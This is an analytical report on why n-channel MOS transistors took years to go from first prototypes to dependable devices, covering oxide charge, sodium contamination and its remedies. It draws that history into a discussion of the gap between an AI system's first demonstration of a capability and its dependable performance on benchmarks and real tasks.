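# From working prototype to dependable device: the delay in n-channel MOS transistors and what it says about AI capabilities

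## The first MOS transistors and the claim drawn from them

The MOS transistor is a silicon switch used in more than 99 percent of the microchips produced today. Two engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first working one in 1959. The transistor has two versions, p-channel and n-channel. By the usual account, only the p-channel version worked at first, and manufacturers needed more than a decade to make the n-channel version practical. This report tests a claim about AI drawn from that history, that when a model does something for the first time, we learn that it is possible but learn little about when people will be able to rely on it.

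The stronger and more interesting version of the claim is that the date of a first success is a poor guide to the date of dependable use. The weaker version is only that doing something once differs from doing it reliably, which hardly anyone would dispute. The n-channel MOS transistor is a single example, so it can't establish the stronger version, however long its delay was. Its history can show what happens during such a delay if the history is accurate, but parts of it are less certain than the usual account suggests.

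### How a MOS transistor works

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly. Adding a trace of phosphorus supplies free electrons, which carry negative charge, and makes the silicon n-type. Boron makes it p-type by leaving gaps where electrons are missing. These gaps, called holes, move through the crystal as if they were positive charges. Where p-type and n-type silicon meet, they form a junction that lets current through easily in one direction and blocks it in the other.

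A MOS transistor has two small regions of one type, the source and the drain, in a body of the other type. Current from source to drain would have to cross two junctions that face opposite ways, so one of them always blocks it. A thin layer of silicon dioxide, an insulator, covers the gap between the two regions. The gate, originally a strip of aluminum, sits on top of the oxide. MOS stands for metal, oxide, semiconductor, which are the layers from top to bottom.

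Clemens (1997), in *Silicon Microelectronics Technology*, draws the n-channel version in its "off" and "on" states. It has a p-type body and an n-type source and drain. A small positive voltage on the gate pushes holes away from the silicon surface, leaving a layer with almost no mobile charge. A higher voltage draws electrons into that layer until a thin region at the surface of the p-type body behaves like n-type silicon. This region, called the channel, connects the source and drain with no junction between them, so current can flow. Almost no current passes through the gate because the oxide insulates it.

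The p-channel version has the opposite polarity. Its body is n-type, its source and drain are p-type, and a negative gate voltage gathers holes into the channel. Electrons move about three times as readily as holes, so n-channel transistors are faster. They are also harder to make, according to the Computer History Museum's semiconductor timeline entry *1960*.

A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it begins to conduct. An n-channel transistor with a threshold of +1 volt is off when its gate is at zero volts and on at +3 volts. Engineers call this enhancement mode, and it suits digital logic, where switches must stay off until a signal arrives. If the threshold is −2 volts, the transistor already conducts at zero and requires a negative gate voltage to turn it off. This is called depletion mode. The gate still controls the current, so the transistor might work well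 in an amplifier, but not in a logic circuit that relies on zero volts to mean "off".

### What Bell Labs built

The idea of controlling current with an electric field was more than thirty years old by 1959. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent application on it in 1926, and Oskar Heil filed another in 1934. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 1* explains that nobody at the time could make semiconductors pure enough to build such a device. William Shockley's group at Bell Labs tried again in the 1940s, but electrons trapped in surface states, at the surface of the semiconductor, shielded the interior from the field. The Computer History Museum's *13 Sextillion & Counting* recounts that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were working on this problem in 1947 when they came upon a different kind of transistor, the bipolar transistor. It works inside the crystal,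 away from the surface, and it dominated electronics for the next two decades.

Surfaces also caused problems in bipolar transistors, so Bell Labs kept a group working on surfaces under M. M. (John) Atalla. The group found that a layer of silicon dioxide, grown on the silicon by heat, greatly reduced the surface states. With that obstacle mostly gone, Atalla and his colleague Dawon Kahng could build the field-effect device that Shockley's group had failed to make.

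Kahng applied for a patent on May 31, 1960. *Electric field controlled semiconductor device*, in the text on Google Patents, describes how he made the device. He started with a silicon wafer made n-type with phosphorus. He grew an oxide on it in water vapor at 1,200 degrees Celsius, opened two windows in the oxide, and diffused boron through them to form two p-type regions about 46 micrometers apart. He then stripped the oxide and grew a new layer 1,000 angstroms (a ten-thousandth of a millimeter) thick, using steam at 650 degrees and 55 atmospheres for forty minutes. He put an aluminum gate on top and connected gold leads to the p-type regions through two holes drilled in the oxide.

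The thinness of the oxide mattered because the gate has to produce a strong field in the silicon from a modest voltage. In its simplest form, ignoring any stray charge in the oxide, the relation in Kahng's patent is

E = (ε₁ / ε₂) × V / t

where E is the field in the silicon, V the gate voltage, t the thickness of the insulator, and ε₁ and ε₂ the dielectric constants of the insulator and the silicon. (A dielectric constant measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field.) Silicon dioxide has a rather low constant, 3.8. Titanium oxide has one of about 100, so a layer 26 times as thick would give the same field. Kahng chose silicon dioxide anyway, because growing 1,000 angstroms of it was easy and depositing more than 26,000 angstroms of titanium oxide was not. The uses he described were regulating a voltage and amplifying a signal.

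The Computer History Museum dates the first working MOS transistor to 1959, while Clemens dates its demonstration to 1960. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of the MOSFET (BTL)* (2019) reports that Atalla and Kahng had the device operating in 1959 and announced it in 1960, which reconciles the two dates.

Bell Labs then stopped pursuing the device. The Computer History Museum explains that it was slow and met no pressing need in the telephone system. EEJournal reports that it ran at a hundredth of the speed of the bipolar transistors of the day, and that its characteristics drifted with temperature and time. *The other transistor* (Arns, 1998) stresses the laboratory's commitment to the transistors it already had. A summary of the historian Ross Bassett's research, on the grant database Grantome, suggests that the new transistor also attracted little attention because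 it broke with the accepted idea of what a transistor was. Kahng did see its promise, and in a January 1961 memorandum he pointed to its "ease of fabrication" and its possible use in integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon.

It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered. But only the slowness and the drift were faults in the device, and a laboratory with no use for a transistor has little reason to fix its faults. Part of the delay between 1959 and dependable use was therefore due to a lack of interest rather than technical difficulty.

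### Did only the p-channel version work?

In the usual account of the first MOS transistors, Atalla and Kahng made both p-channel and n-channel devices and found that only the p-channel ones worked. The source given for this is pages 321 to 323 of a book by the engineer Bo Lojek.

Lojek (2007) calls *History of Semiconductor Engineering* a personal story and warns that his "recollection of events may be biased". By then he had worked for almost forty years as a diffusion engineer, a specialist in introducing impurities such as boron into silicon, so his career began in the 1960s, after the events at Bell Labs. He therefore writes about 1959 as a later historian, and his claim is as reliable as the documents behind it.

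One document from the time, Kahng's patent, supports half of the claim. The device Kahng reports making has p-type regions in an n-type wafer, so it was a p-channel transistor. He also states that the invention could use the opposite arrangement, but he describes no n-channel specimen, working or failed. I would not read much into this omission.

 
Patent applicants want broad coverage and have no reason to list the specimens that failed.

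The patent's wording may have added to the confusion. It calls the strip of silicon between the two p-type regions "the n-type channel", because the strip is n-type when the gate is idle. Engineers today name a transistor after the layer of charge that the gate creates, so they would call the same device p-channel. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes the patent's drawing as p-type silicon with n-type regions, the reverse of what Kahng's patent describes.

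Later histories don't settle the matter. The abstract of Sah's *Evolution of the MOS transistor* (1988), a long review by one of the field's pioneers, dates the laboratory demonstration to 1960 and does not mention polarity. EEJournal reports that Atalla and Kahng went on to develop both p-channel and n-channel transistors after Bell Labs lost interest. This is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that the n-channel ones failed, though the article gives neither dates nor test results. Kahng's memorandum of January 1961 is the document most likely to settle the question, but the remark usually quoted from it is about ease of fabrication and has no bearing on polarity.

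The claim that an n-channel transistor was made alongside the first p-channel one and failed remains unconfirmed, but it is plausible. Positive charge in the early oxides tended to turn n-channel transistors on when they should have been off, and an experimenter looking for a switch could fairly have called that a failure. In the early 1960s, the engineer Frank Wanlass at Fairchild Semiconductor wanted to combine n-channel and p-channel transistors in one circuit, but according to IEEE Spectrum, only p-channel devices were available to him. That fits the usual account but doesn't show what happened at Bell Labs in 1959.

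The uncertainty affects when to start counting the delay. If the usual account is right, Bell Labs had no working n-channel transistor in 1959, which contradicts the claim of a "first working NMOS prototype" in that year. A safer starting point is 1962, when Steven Hofstein and Fred Heiman at the electronics company RCA built an experimental integrated device with 16 transistors, all n-channel. Counting from 1962 shortens the wait for commercial n-channel memory chips, which arrived in 1972, from thirteen years to ten.

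### What "works" can mean

The end date is no more certain than the start date, because "works" can mean that a single device operates in a laboratory, that other people can make one too, or that a factory produces it in volume and customers find it good enough to keep buying.

The first two events came close together for the MOS transistor. The Computer History Museum records that within a year of the Bell Labs device, Karl Zaininger and Charles Mueller had made a MOS transistor at RCA, and C. T. Sah had built a related device at Fairchild. Commercial products followed in 1964, including an n-channel transistor from RCA for amplifying signals. By the loosest commercial standard, n-channel technology therefore "worked" eight years before the memory chips of 1972. But a single transistor in an amplifier is much easier to get right than a chip with thousands of them, where one bad transistor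 may ruin the whole chip. A manufacturer can test single transistors and throw out the bad ones, and a circuit designer can adjust the voltages to suit an odd threshold.

Clemens remarks that the MOS transistor was simple to build and that manufacturing it depended only on an electrically reproducible boundary between silicon and oxide. Achieving such a boundary took much of the 1960s.

These distinctions also apply to AI, with small changes. A demonstration is evidence that a system has done something at least once under chosen conditions. A system is dependable when it succeeds at a stated rate under stated conditions of use and keeps its failures within stated limits. The delay is the time from demonstration to dependability, so measuring it requires both dates and the standard for dependability. For a transistor, the standard might be a threshold voltage that stays within half a volt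 of its design value after a thousand hours at high temperature. For an AI system, it might be 99 correct results in 100, with any errors being ones a user can undo.

Much of the evidence about AI concerns agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might search a company's files, or edit a program, run it, and try again when it fails. Researchers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can hide the difference between a demonstration and dependable performance. Suppose two agents each score 60 percent on a benchmark of 100 tasks. One may solve the same 60 tasks every time and always fail the other 40. The other may have a 60 percent chance of solving each task, so that over enough attempts it solves every task at least once but isn't dependable on any of them.

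## Why the same charge spoiled n-channel devices and spared p-channel ones

The oxide in early MOS transistors contained positive charge, which pulls electrons toward the silicon surface just as a positive gate voltage does. An n-channel transistor conducts when electrons gather at that surface, so enough oxide charge turns it on even with its gate at zero volts. A p-channel transistor conducts when holes gather there. Positive charge repels holes, so the transistor stays off at zero volts and needs a larger negative gate voltage to turn on. TrueNano's *MOSFET circuits and technology*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as the reason manufacturers around 1970 preferred p-channel transistors even though holes move more slowly than electrons.

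That explains the direction of the effect but not its size. A short calculation shows how little charge was needed to cause it, and why an n-channel transistor could work when it left the factory and fail later.

### The threshold equation

The gate, the oxide and the silicon form a capacitor, with the oxide as the insulator between two plates. Its capacitance per square centimeter, C, is the charge it stores for each volt across it. For an n-channel transistor, the threshold voltage is

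Vₜ = W + B + D/C − Q/C

and for a p-channel transistor it is

Vₜ = W − B − D/C − Q/C

where B, D and Q are all positive numbers. NPTEL, an Indian program of online engineering courses, divides the threshold into the same four parts.

W is the gate's work function minus the silicon's. A material's work function is the voltage needed to pull an electron out of it. Electrons leave aluminum more easily than silicon, so a few move to the silicon when a circuit connects the two. This has the same effect as a small positive gate voltage, so W is negative.

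B stands for band bending, the voltage between the surface of the silicon and its interior when the channel forms. (Physicists draw the energies available to electrons as bands, and a voltage inside the silicon makes the bands slope.) University of Maryland's *MOSFET threshold* uses the usual definition, in which an n-channel transistor reaches threshold when electrons are as concentrated at the surface as holes are in the interior. Heavier doping raises B.

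D is the depletion charge. When the gate pushes holes away from the surface, the boron atoms that supplied them are left with a negative charge. Balancing that charge takes an extra D/C volts on the gate.

Q is the positive charge in the oxide, treated as if all of it lay against the silicon. Dividing Q by C gives a voltage.

Going from n-channel to p-channel reverses the signs of B and D, because the silicon is doped with phosphorus instead of boron and the gate has to attract holes. The sign of Q stays the same, so positive oxide charge makes both thresholds more negative by the same number of volts. This moves the n-channel device's positive threshold toward zero and then past it, but moves the p-channel device's negative threshold further from zero.

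### A worked example

Take a transistor with an aluminum gate, an oxide 200 nanometers thick, and 10¹⁵ doping atoms per cubic centimeter of silicon. Suppose the oxide holds 5 × 10¹¹ positive charges per square centimeter, each equal in size to an electron's charge.

The capacitance is the permittivity of silicon dioxide divided by its thickness:

C = (3.9 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹⁴) / (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.73 × 10⁻⁸ farads per square centimeter

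The oxide charge is 5 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, or 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs per square centimeter. Dividing it by C gives a shift of 4.64 volts.

The other terms depend on the bulk potential, a measure of how strongly the doping has changed the silicon. NPTEL's *The MOS Capacitor* calculates it as 0.29 volts for this doping, and B is twice that. For an aluminum gate, Razaghi's *Semiconductor Devices* gives W as −0.51 volts minus the bulk potential on p-type silicon and −0.51 volts plus the bulk potential on n-type. D is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs per square centimeter for either type.

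| Contribution to the threshold, in volts | n-channel | p-channel |
|---|---|---|
| Work function difference (W) | −0.80 | −0.22 |
| Band bending (B) | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Depletion charge (D/C) | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| **Threshold with a clean oxide** | **+0.59** | **−1.61** |
| Oxide charge (Q/C) | −4.64 | −4.64 |
| **Threshold with the oxide charge** | **−4.05** | **−6.25** |

The calculation assumes room temperature, even doping, a source and body at the same voltage, and no charge trapped in surface states. It also assumes that oxides on n-type and p-type silicon hold the same amount of charge. That is reasonable for charge left over from growing the oxide, which Razaghi describes as independent of the doping. With a doping of 10¹⁷ and a 20-nanometer oxide, the same steps give clean thresholds of +0.88 and −1.90 volts, which match TrueNano's worked figures.

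The charge shifted both transistors' threshold voltages by 4.64 volts, but only the p-channel transistor still works in a logic circuit. Signals in n-channel logic run between zero and some positive voltage. The contaminated n-channel transistor needs −4.05 volts to turn off, and no other transistor in the circuit can supply a negative voltage, so it never turns off. P-channel logic already uses negative voltages. The contaminated p-channel transistor needs a voltage more negative than −6.25 volts to turn on, which the designer can provide with a larger power supply.

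The n-channel transistor also has much less margin. Its clean threshold is only 0.59 volts above zero, and about 6 × 10¹⁰ positive charges per square centimeter, an eighth of the amount in the example, would lower the threshold to zero. No amount of positive charge can turn the p-channel transistor on at zero gate voltage.

Early oxides seem to have held far more charge than that. *Wanlass's CMOS circuit* (Riezenman, 1991) reports that the first p-channel transistors Frank Wanlass made at Fairchild had thresholds of 10 to 20 volts. If oxide charge caused the excess, and if the oxide and doping were like those in the example, the oxide held between 9 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹² charges per square centimeter. An n-channel transistor with the same oxide would have had a threshold between −8 and −18 volts. The n-channel transistors Wanlass then built were depletion-mode devices, and he had to apply a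 negative voltage to the silicon body to make them switch off at zero gate voltage.

A thinner oxide would not have solved the n-channel transistor's problem. Kahng's patent describes an oxide of 100 nanometers, half the thickness in the example. Halving the thickness halves the shift from a given charge, but it also halves D/C, one of the terms that keep the n-channel threshold above zero. With the same doping, the clean threshold would fall to about +0.18 volts, and 4 × 10¹⁰ charges per square centimeter would cancel it. If Bell Labs made an n-channel transistor in 1959, it was therefore very probably on at zero gate voltage.

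### Charge that moves and charge that stays

So far we have treated the oxide charge as fixed in place, but some of it moved. In *A Scientist's Perspective on the Early Days of MOS Technology*, Deal, a chemist who joined Fairchild's oxide group in 1963, distinguishes four kinds of charge in oxides grown on silicon. Two of them matter most here.

Fixed oxide charge lies in the oxide close to the silicon. Deal's group attributed it to missing bonds between silicon and oxygen atoms, and found that the amount depended on the last high-temperature step in manufacturing. The charge shifts the threshold once, by an amount a manufacturer can measure before selling the transistor. Eliminating sodium contamination does not remove this charge, because sodium does not cause it.

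Mobile ions are charged atoms of impurities such as sodium and lithium, which can travel through the oxide. They are also positive, but their effect on the threshold changes as they move. (The other two kinds are charge trapped in surface states and charge trapped within the oxide, often by radiation.)

An ion's position matters because negative charge in the gate and in the silicon has to balance it, and the nearer of the two supplies more. When an ion sits against the gate, electrons in the metal balance it almost completely and the silicon is unaffected. When it sits against the silicon, nearly all of the balancing electrons are at the silicon surface, where they can form a channel. For ions at a distance x from the gate, in an oxide of thickness t, the shift is

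shift = −(Q/C) × (x/t)

It is zero at the gate and reaches its full value at the silicon, as TrueNano's *MOS analysis* also explains.

The gate voltage determines which way the positive ions in the oxide move. An n-channel transistor needs a positive gate voltage to turn on, which pushes the ions toward the silicon, where they do the most harm. Because a p-channel transistor turns on with a negative voltage, its ions are pulled toward the gate, where they do the least harm. *MOSFET non-idealities* (Klimeck, 2012) sketches the ions at about a tenth of the way across the oxide from the gate after a negative gate voltage, and nine-tenths of the way after a positive one.

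Suppose that all 5 × 10¹¹ charges in the worked example are mobile ions that start a tenth of the way across. They shift the threshold by only 0.46 volts, which leaves the n-channel transistor with a threshold of +0.13 volts. It is therefore off at zero and passes a simple test. Ordinary use then drives the ions to nine-tenths of the way across, which lowers the threshold to −3.59 volts and leaves the transistor always on.

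The p-channel transistor has a threshold of −2.07 volts when its ions are a tenth of the way from the gate to the silicon, and use tends to keep them there. Even if they moved, the threshold would stay between −1.61 volts, with every ion at the gate, and −6.25 volts, with every ion at the silicon, so the transistor would remain off at zero gate voltage. The same movement shifts the n-channel transistor's threshold from +0.59 to −4.05 volts, which turns it on at zero gate voltage when it should be off.

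Heat makes the ions move faster, and engineers use this to measure them. Doolittle's *Semiconductor Device and Material Characterization* describes a test that applies a positive gate voltage for five to ten minutes at 150 to 200 degrees Celsius. The voltage produces a field of about a million volts per centimeter, or 20 volts across a 200-nanometer oxide. The engineer cools the device with the voltage still on, so the ions stay in place, and measures it at room temperature. Repeating the procedure with a negative voltage sends the ions back to the gate. Fixed charge affects both measurements equally, so the difference between them, multiplied by C, gives the mobile charge alone.

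### How little contamination it took

Deal reports that 200-nanometer oxides in the early 1960s drifted by 50 volts or more at temperatures of 200 degrees or lower. If the ions crossed the whole oxide, the number responsible for a 50-volt drift is

(50 × 1.73 × 10⁻⁸) / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 5.4 × 10¹² ions per square centimeter

If they crossed only part of it, there must have been more of them.

That is less than one ion for every hundred surface atoms, since a silicon surface has roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms per square centimeter. If the ions were sodium, those on one square centimeter would weigh about 0.2 billionths of a gram. A grain of table salt weighing 0.06 milligrams contains enough sodium to contaminate more than ten square meters of oxide to this level. In one of Doolittle's example measurements, a 100-nanometer oxide has 1.3 × 10¹⁰ mobile ions per square centimeter, about 1/400 as many,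 which could shift the threshold by only 0.06 volts.

The high contamination of early devices harmed p-channel transistors too. The historian Ross Bassett, in Electrochemical Society Interface (2007), writes that before Fairchild's research program began, the characteristics of a MOS transistor might vary by more than a hundred volts with time, temperature and operating conditions. He judges that this made MOS transistors of any kind useless as products. A circuit designer could put up with a p-channel transistor that needed an extra 5 volts, but not with one that might need an extra 100, even if it never turned on by mistake. P-channel transistors became usable once contamination fell to a level that still ruined n-channel logic.

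P-channel transistors were still not perfectly stable. In *Reliability of MOS devices*, Shankar (1977) tested about 400 commercial p-channel transistors, some for up to 15,000 hours. In one test, 24 transistors spent 260 hours at 140 degrees with +28 volts on the gate, the polarity that drives ions toward the silicon. Every threshold became more negative, and the average went from −4.53 to −4.92 volts.

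With −28 volts, the thresholds should have moved toward zero and stopped if mobile ions were the only cause. The average in a batch of 22 transistors did move from −4.45 to −4.20 volts in the first 120 hours, but by 1,500 hours it had reached −4.63 volts. Shankar attributes this to two competing processes. Ions moved to the gate fairly quickly, while a strong negative voltage slowly created new positive charge in the incompletely oxidized silicon near the boundary. The second process is a hypothesis that the tests fit but do not prove. Whether or not it is correct, a negative gate voltage keeps a p-channel transistor safe from mobile ions but not from every source of drift.

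These drifts did little harm to transistors with thresholds near −4.5 volts, but they would have mattered much more in n-channel transistors. The drift of 0.39 volts under positive voltage, in oxides about 130 nanometers thick, corresponds to about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ions per square centimeter, roughly an eightieth of the number that produces a 50-volt drift. If the same number of ions crossed the 200-nanometer oxide of the worked example, they would still shift the threshold by 0.6 volts and leave the n-channel transistor on the verge of conducting at zero gate voltage.

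### Why anyone persisted with n-channel transistors

With p-channel transistors so much more forgiving, manufacturers needed a good reason to bother with the other polarity. The reason was speed. Once a transistor is fully on, the current through it is roughly

I = ½ μ C (w/l) (V − Vₜ)²

where V is the gate voltage, w and l are the width and length of the channel, and μ is the mobility, which measures how fast electrons or holes move in a given electric field. The threefold difference in mobility between electrons and holes therefore becomes a threefold difference in current, for transistors of the same size with their gates the same number of volts past threshold.

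Current sets the speed because the output of one transistor usually drives the gates of others. Each gate is a small capacitor, and its voltage can't change until enough charge has flowed in or out. Tripling the current cuts this time to a third. A designer could match the current by making the p-channel transistor three times as wide, but it would then take up more of the chip, and its larger gate would have more capacitance for the previous transistor to charge. TrueNano makes the same point about capacitance and attributes the later switch from p-channel to n-channel chips to the electron's higher mobility.

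Contamination made the p-channel transistor's disadvantage worse. To get 5 volts past threshold, the p-channel transistor in the worked example needs 11.25 volts on its gate, compared with 5.59 volts for an n-channel transistor with a clean oxide. The energy to charge a capacitor rises with the square of the voltage, so if the supplies matched those gate voltages, the p-channel transistor would use about four times as much energy per switching operation for the same capacitance. Manufacturers who chose p-channel chips accepted slower circuits and higher voltages to get transistors that turned off.

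The harm done by oxide charge also depended on the circuit, since a transistor that conducts at zero volts can be used in an amplifier but not in a logic chip. To judge whether a transistor was good enough, an engineer had to know how much charge the oxide held, which way it would shift the threshold, and what the circuit could tolerate. An AI model's error rate is likewise not enough to judge whether the model is good enough for a task. A model that misses one software bug in twenty can be a valuable second reviewer but a poor choice as the only check on the code that controls a pacemaker.

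## How sodium was found and brought under control

In the early 1960s, researchers at Fairchild could easily make a working MOS transistor, but not a stable one. Their research director, Gordon Moore, recalls in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998) that the transistors drifted when there was voltage on the gate, and faster when they were hot. Deal put this drift at 50 volts or more, and Ross Bassett, in *The Electrochemical Society Interface* (2007), put it at over a hundred.

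Frank Wanlass had read about RCA's cadmium sulfide field-effect transistors, which, Riezenman reports, could change dramatically after a few hours on a shelf. He joined Fairchild in August 1962 hoping that silicon would not have this problem. EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 3* describes him testing his silicon transistors by heating each one with a cigarette lighter while an instrument displayed its characteristics. All the p-channel transistors drifted badly, and none of the n-channel ones worked at all. The n-channel transistors may only have failed to turn off, since Riezenman describes some that Wanlass could use once he applied an extra voltage to the body.

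Researchers argued at technical meetings about the cause, and Deal lists some of their candidates. Ions might be moving along the surface of the oxide. Oxygen vacancies (gaps left by missing oxygen atoms) or protons from water or hydrogen might be carrying positive charge through it. Polar molecules, which are positive at one end and negative at the other, might be turning to line up with the field. Other researchers suspected slow traps, defects that take a long time to capture or release charge, or hetero-junctions, the boundaries between unlike materials.

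The direction of the drift helped a little in narrowing down the cause. A positive gate voltage made the threshold more negative, whereas electrons moving from the silicon into traps in the oxide would have made it more positive. But sodium ions, protons, charged vacancies and rotating molecules would all have made it more negative.

### Suspecting the metal, then the filament

Ed Snow joined Fairchild in 1963 with a doctorate on how ions migrate through quartz, a form of silicon dioxide. Bassett dates Snow's breakthrough to October of that year.

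Snow began with the idea that some gate metals might give more stable devices than others. The usual way to make an aluminum gate was to evaporate the metal from a hot tungsten filament in a vacuum. Platinum and tantalum have such high melting points that Snow heated them with an electron beam instead. Devices with platinum or tantalum gates were more stable than those with aluminum ones.

Snow had changed both the metal and the way he heated it, so either the aluminum or the heating method could have caused the instability. He then evaporated aluminum with the electron beam, and those devices were stable too, so the problem was the filament method. To find out what the filament might be adding, he deliberately contaminated devices with sodium, lithium, magnesium or calcium, and sodium caused the largest drifts. Researchers later learned that the tungsten wire had passed through a die lubricated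 with sodium during its manufacture. Heating the filament evaporated that sodium along with the aluminum.

Experiments with deliberate contamination showed that sodium could cause drift, but not that ordinary devices contained enough of it to do so. *Impurities and Interface States in the SiO2/Si System* (Kuper, 1967) describes the work that supplied the missing evidence. Researchers first found sodium in oxides that nobody had contaminated on purpose. Kuper's group then compared the position of the sodium with the electrical behavior of the same samples.

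*Design, Development, Fabrication, and Delivery of Improved MOS Transistors* (Schlegel), a report that the electronics company Philco wrote for NASA in late 1965, describes the method. The group used neutrons to make the sodium radioactive, then etched the oxide away in thin layers and measured the radioactivity as they went. The amount of sodium in the 100 nanometers of oxide nearest the silicon correlated well with the electrical shift. This correlation is much stronger evidence against the rival explanations than the contamination experiment alone, at least for the largest drifts.

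### Wanlass or Snow?

Riezenman, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 1991, credits Wanlass with the discovery. In this account, Wanlass suspected that aluminum was diffusing into the oxide and looked for a more inert metal. He then found that aluminum from an electron-beam evaporator gave stable devices, so he began to suspect contamination instead. Further investigation revealed sodium in both the tungsten and the aluminum.

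Wanlass told the story a little differently when Bassett interviewed him in 1994. According to EEJournal, he was driving on the freeway one Sunday when he realized, "It's got to be sodium." He knew from his university work that sodium passes easily through quartz, and he had sent some aluminum wire away for chemical analysis. He tried platinum, which he had to scratch into shape by hand because no chemical would etch it, then gold and other metals, and finally electron-beam aluminum. EEJournal traces the sodium to the die used to make the aluminum wire, not to the tungsten filament.

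Moore gives a third version, in which the first stable gates were made of molybdenum and the researchers had been trying to change the threshold, not fix the drift. He doesn't credit any individual.

The dates are hard to reconcile. Riezenman places the sodium finding before Wanlass's idea of combining n-channel and p-channel transistors, which Wanlass and his manager presented at a conference in February 1963. If that order is right, Wanlass was at least eight months ahead of Snow. But that order is based on what people remembered decades later, and Wanlass's laboratory notebooks are lost. The evidence for Snow's experiments is better because Bassett cites Fairchild progress reports from 1963. Wanlass may well have noticed that the electron beam helped and guessed the cause before Snow ran the controlled tests.

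Both men had learned while studying at the University of Utah that ions move through quartz. Schlegel also cites glass technologists' research on how such ions move. The missing knowledge was therefore available in a neighboring field, but semiconductor researchers had to recognize that it applied to their oxides.

### A quick test for charge

To choose among explanations, and later among remedies, researchers had to measure the charge in many oxides. Earlier methods tracked how the gate voltage changed a field-effect device's ability to carry current. Deal describes these methods as more complicated than their replacement, which used a capacitor made of silicon, oxide and metal, with no source or drain.

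Snow and Deal (1968), in *Polarization Effects in Insulating Films on Silicon*, explain how it behaves on n-type silicon. A positive gate voltage draws electrons to the silicon surface, and the measured capacitance is that of the oxide, C. A sufficiently negative voltage drives the electrons away, leaving a layer with almost no mobile electrons. This layer acts as a second capacitor, Cₛ, in series with the oxide, and the total capacitance falls to

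(C × Cₛ) / (C + Cₛ)

For the oxide and doping in the earlier worked example, C is 1.73 × 10⁻⁸ farads per square centimeter and Cₛ falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the measuring signal alternates too fast for holes to follow, the total capacitance drops to about 0.71 × 10⁻⁸, or 40 percent of C.

A graph of capacitance against gate voltage therefore has a step in it. Positive charge in the oxide moves the step toward negative voltages, by the same amount as it shifts a transistor's threshold. To test for mobile ions, an engineer heats the capacitor with a voltage on the gate and measures how far the step moves. In Kuper's 540-nanometer-thick oxides, each volt of movement corresponded to 4 × 10¹⁰ charges per square centimeter. Someone who could read the curve to a tenth of a volt could detect one ion for about every 175,000 atoms on the silicon surface.

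To find the charge from a single curve, rather than the change in charge between two, researchers needed to know what curve a clean oxide should produce. Andrew Grove, a chemical engineer who later ran the chip maker Intel, worked out the electrical analysis in his first week at Fairchild in 1963. In the oral history *Andrew S. Grove*, Grove (2004) recalls getting the problem on a Monday and finishing a report by Friday, helped by some programming skills that few people at local companies had. His comparison of theory and experiment suggested a fixed charge, not the surface states that other researchers expected. Surface states gain and lose charge as the gate voltage changes, which distorts the curve, while a fixed charge only moves it sideways. Grove recalls that established experts treated his conclusion as heresy.

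Speed mattered because sodium could come from many places. To find a source, researchers had to change one step of the process, make new samples and measure them, then repeat this for the next step. A capacitor needed only an oxide and some metal, so it was much quicker to make than a transistor. Heating a capacitor took minutes, while the life tests Shankar later ran on finished transistors took up to 15,000 hours, or about twenty months.

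The electrical test could miss sodium because it detects only charge. Kuper drove ions back toward the gate until an oxide looked electrically clean, then found by radioactive tracing that appreciable sodium remained near the silicon. Something in the oxide was apparently neutralizing the sodium's charge.

### Keeping sodium out and holding it still

Schlegel considered prevention the best remedy. Electron-beam evaporation helped by avoiding the contaminated filament. According to Riezenman, it also helped because a shutter protected the wafers until the aluminum was hot enough to evaporate, and by then the sodium, which boils at a much lower temperature, had escaped.

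Enigmatic Consulting's *Gettering and Transport of Mobile Ions* mentions other sources of sodium, including human handling, contaminated solutions, and the quartz furnace tubes in which manufacturers grew their oxides. Sodium passes through hot quartz as easily as through the oxide on a chip, so even a furnace with a clean interior could contaminate wafers. Manufacturers cleaned the tubes with chlorine compounds. They could also add hydrogen chloride to the oxygen during oxidation, which Deal lists as a way to capture alkali contaminants such as sodium. Chlorine combines with sodium to form a salt that can evaporate at furnace temperatures.

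Work on cleaning continued for years. RCA Review's *New Process Technologies for Microelectronics* (1970) includes a paper on cleaning silicon with hydrogen peroxide solutions and two radiochemical studies of how contaminants reach the silicon surface. Small process details could also matter. Kuper found that sodium evaporated from oxides above 800 degrees Celsius in dry nitrogen, but more slowly when the wafers were stacked close together.

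Cleaning reduces the number of sodium ions, and phosphosilicate glass, which is silicon dioxide containing phosphorus, traps those that remain. Early manufacturers formed this glass on top of the gate oxide before adding the gate. Bassett writes that Donald Kerr and other IBM engineers discovered its benefits while trying to reduce leakage in bipolar transistors. Their colleagues Jerome Eldridge and Pieter Balk then used thin layers of it to stabilize MOS devices.

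Nobody was sure why the phosphorus glass worked. One theory was that the phosphorus brought negatively charged oxygen atoms into the glass, and these attracted sodium. Schlegel reports two alternatives. The glass might be denser and so slow the ions down, or it might conduct better and so weaken the field pushing them. Kuper's group traced the sodium and found that it did collect in the glass, and even more at the boundary between the glass and the oxide. A 2016 update from Enigmatic Consulting still describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

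The glass had two drawbacks. Kuper found that a voltage could still move some of the trapped sodium during hot tests. More phosphorus trapped more ions, but it also made the glass polarize under a steady voltage, which shifted the threshold again. *Phosphosilicate glass stabilization of FET devices* (Balk and Eldridge, 1969) reported that the right compromise between thickness and phosphorus content could keep the threshold stable to within 0.1 volts per 100 nanometers of oxide. For the 200-nanometer oxide in the earlier example, that allows a shift of 0.2 volts. A p-channel transistor could easily tolerate this shift, but it is about a third of the n-channel transistor's 0.59-volt margin above zero.

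Manufacturers later avoided much of this problem by depositing the glass after they had formed the transistor. The trapped ions were then outside the gate oxide, and the glass could be thicker and contain less phosphorus. A covering of silicon nitride, through which sodium moves very slowly, kept out contamination from the surroundings. Enigmatic Consulting cites measurements from the 1990s that still found significant sodium in chips from many manufacturers, but the chips worked because the sodium stayed away from the gate oxide.

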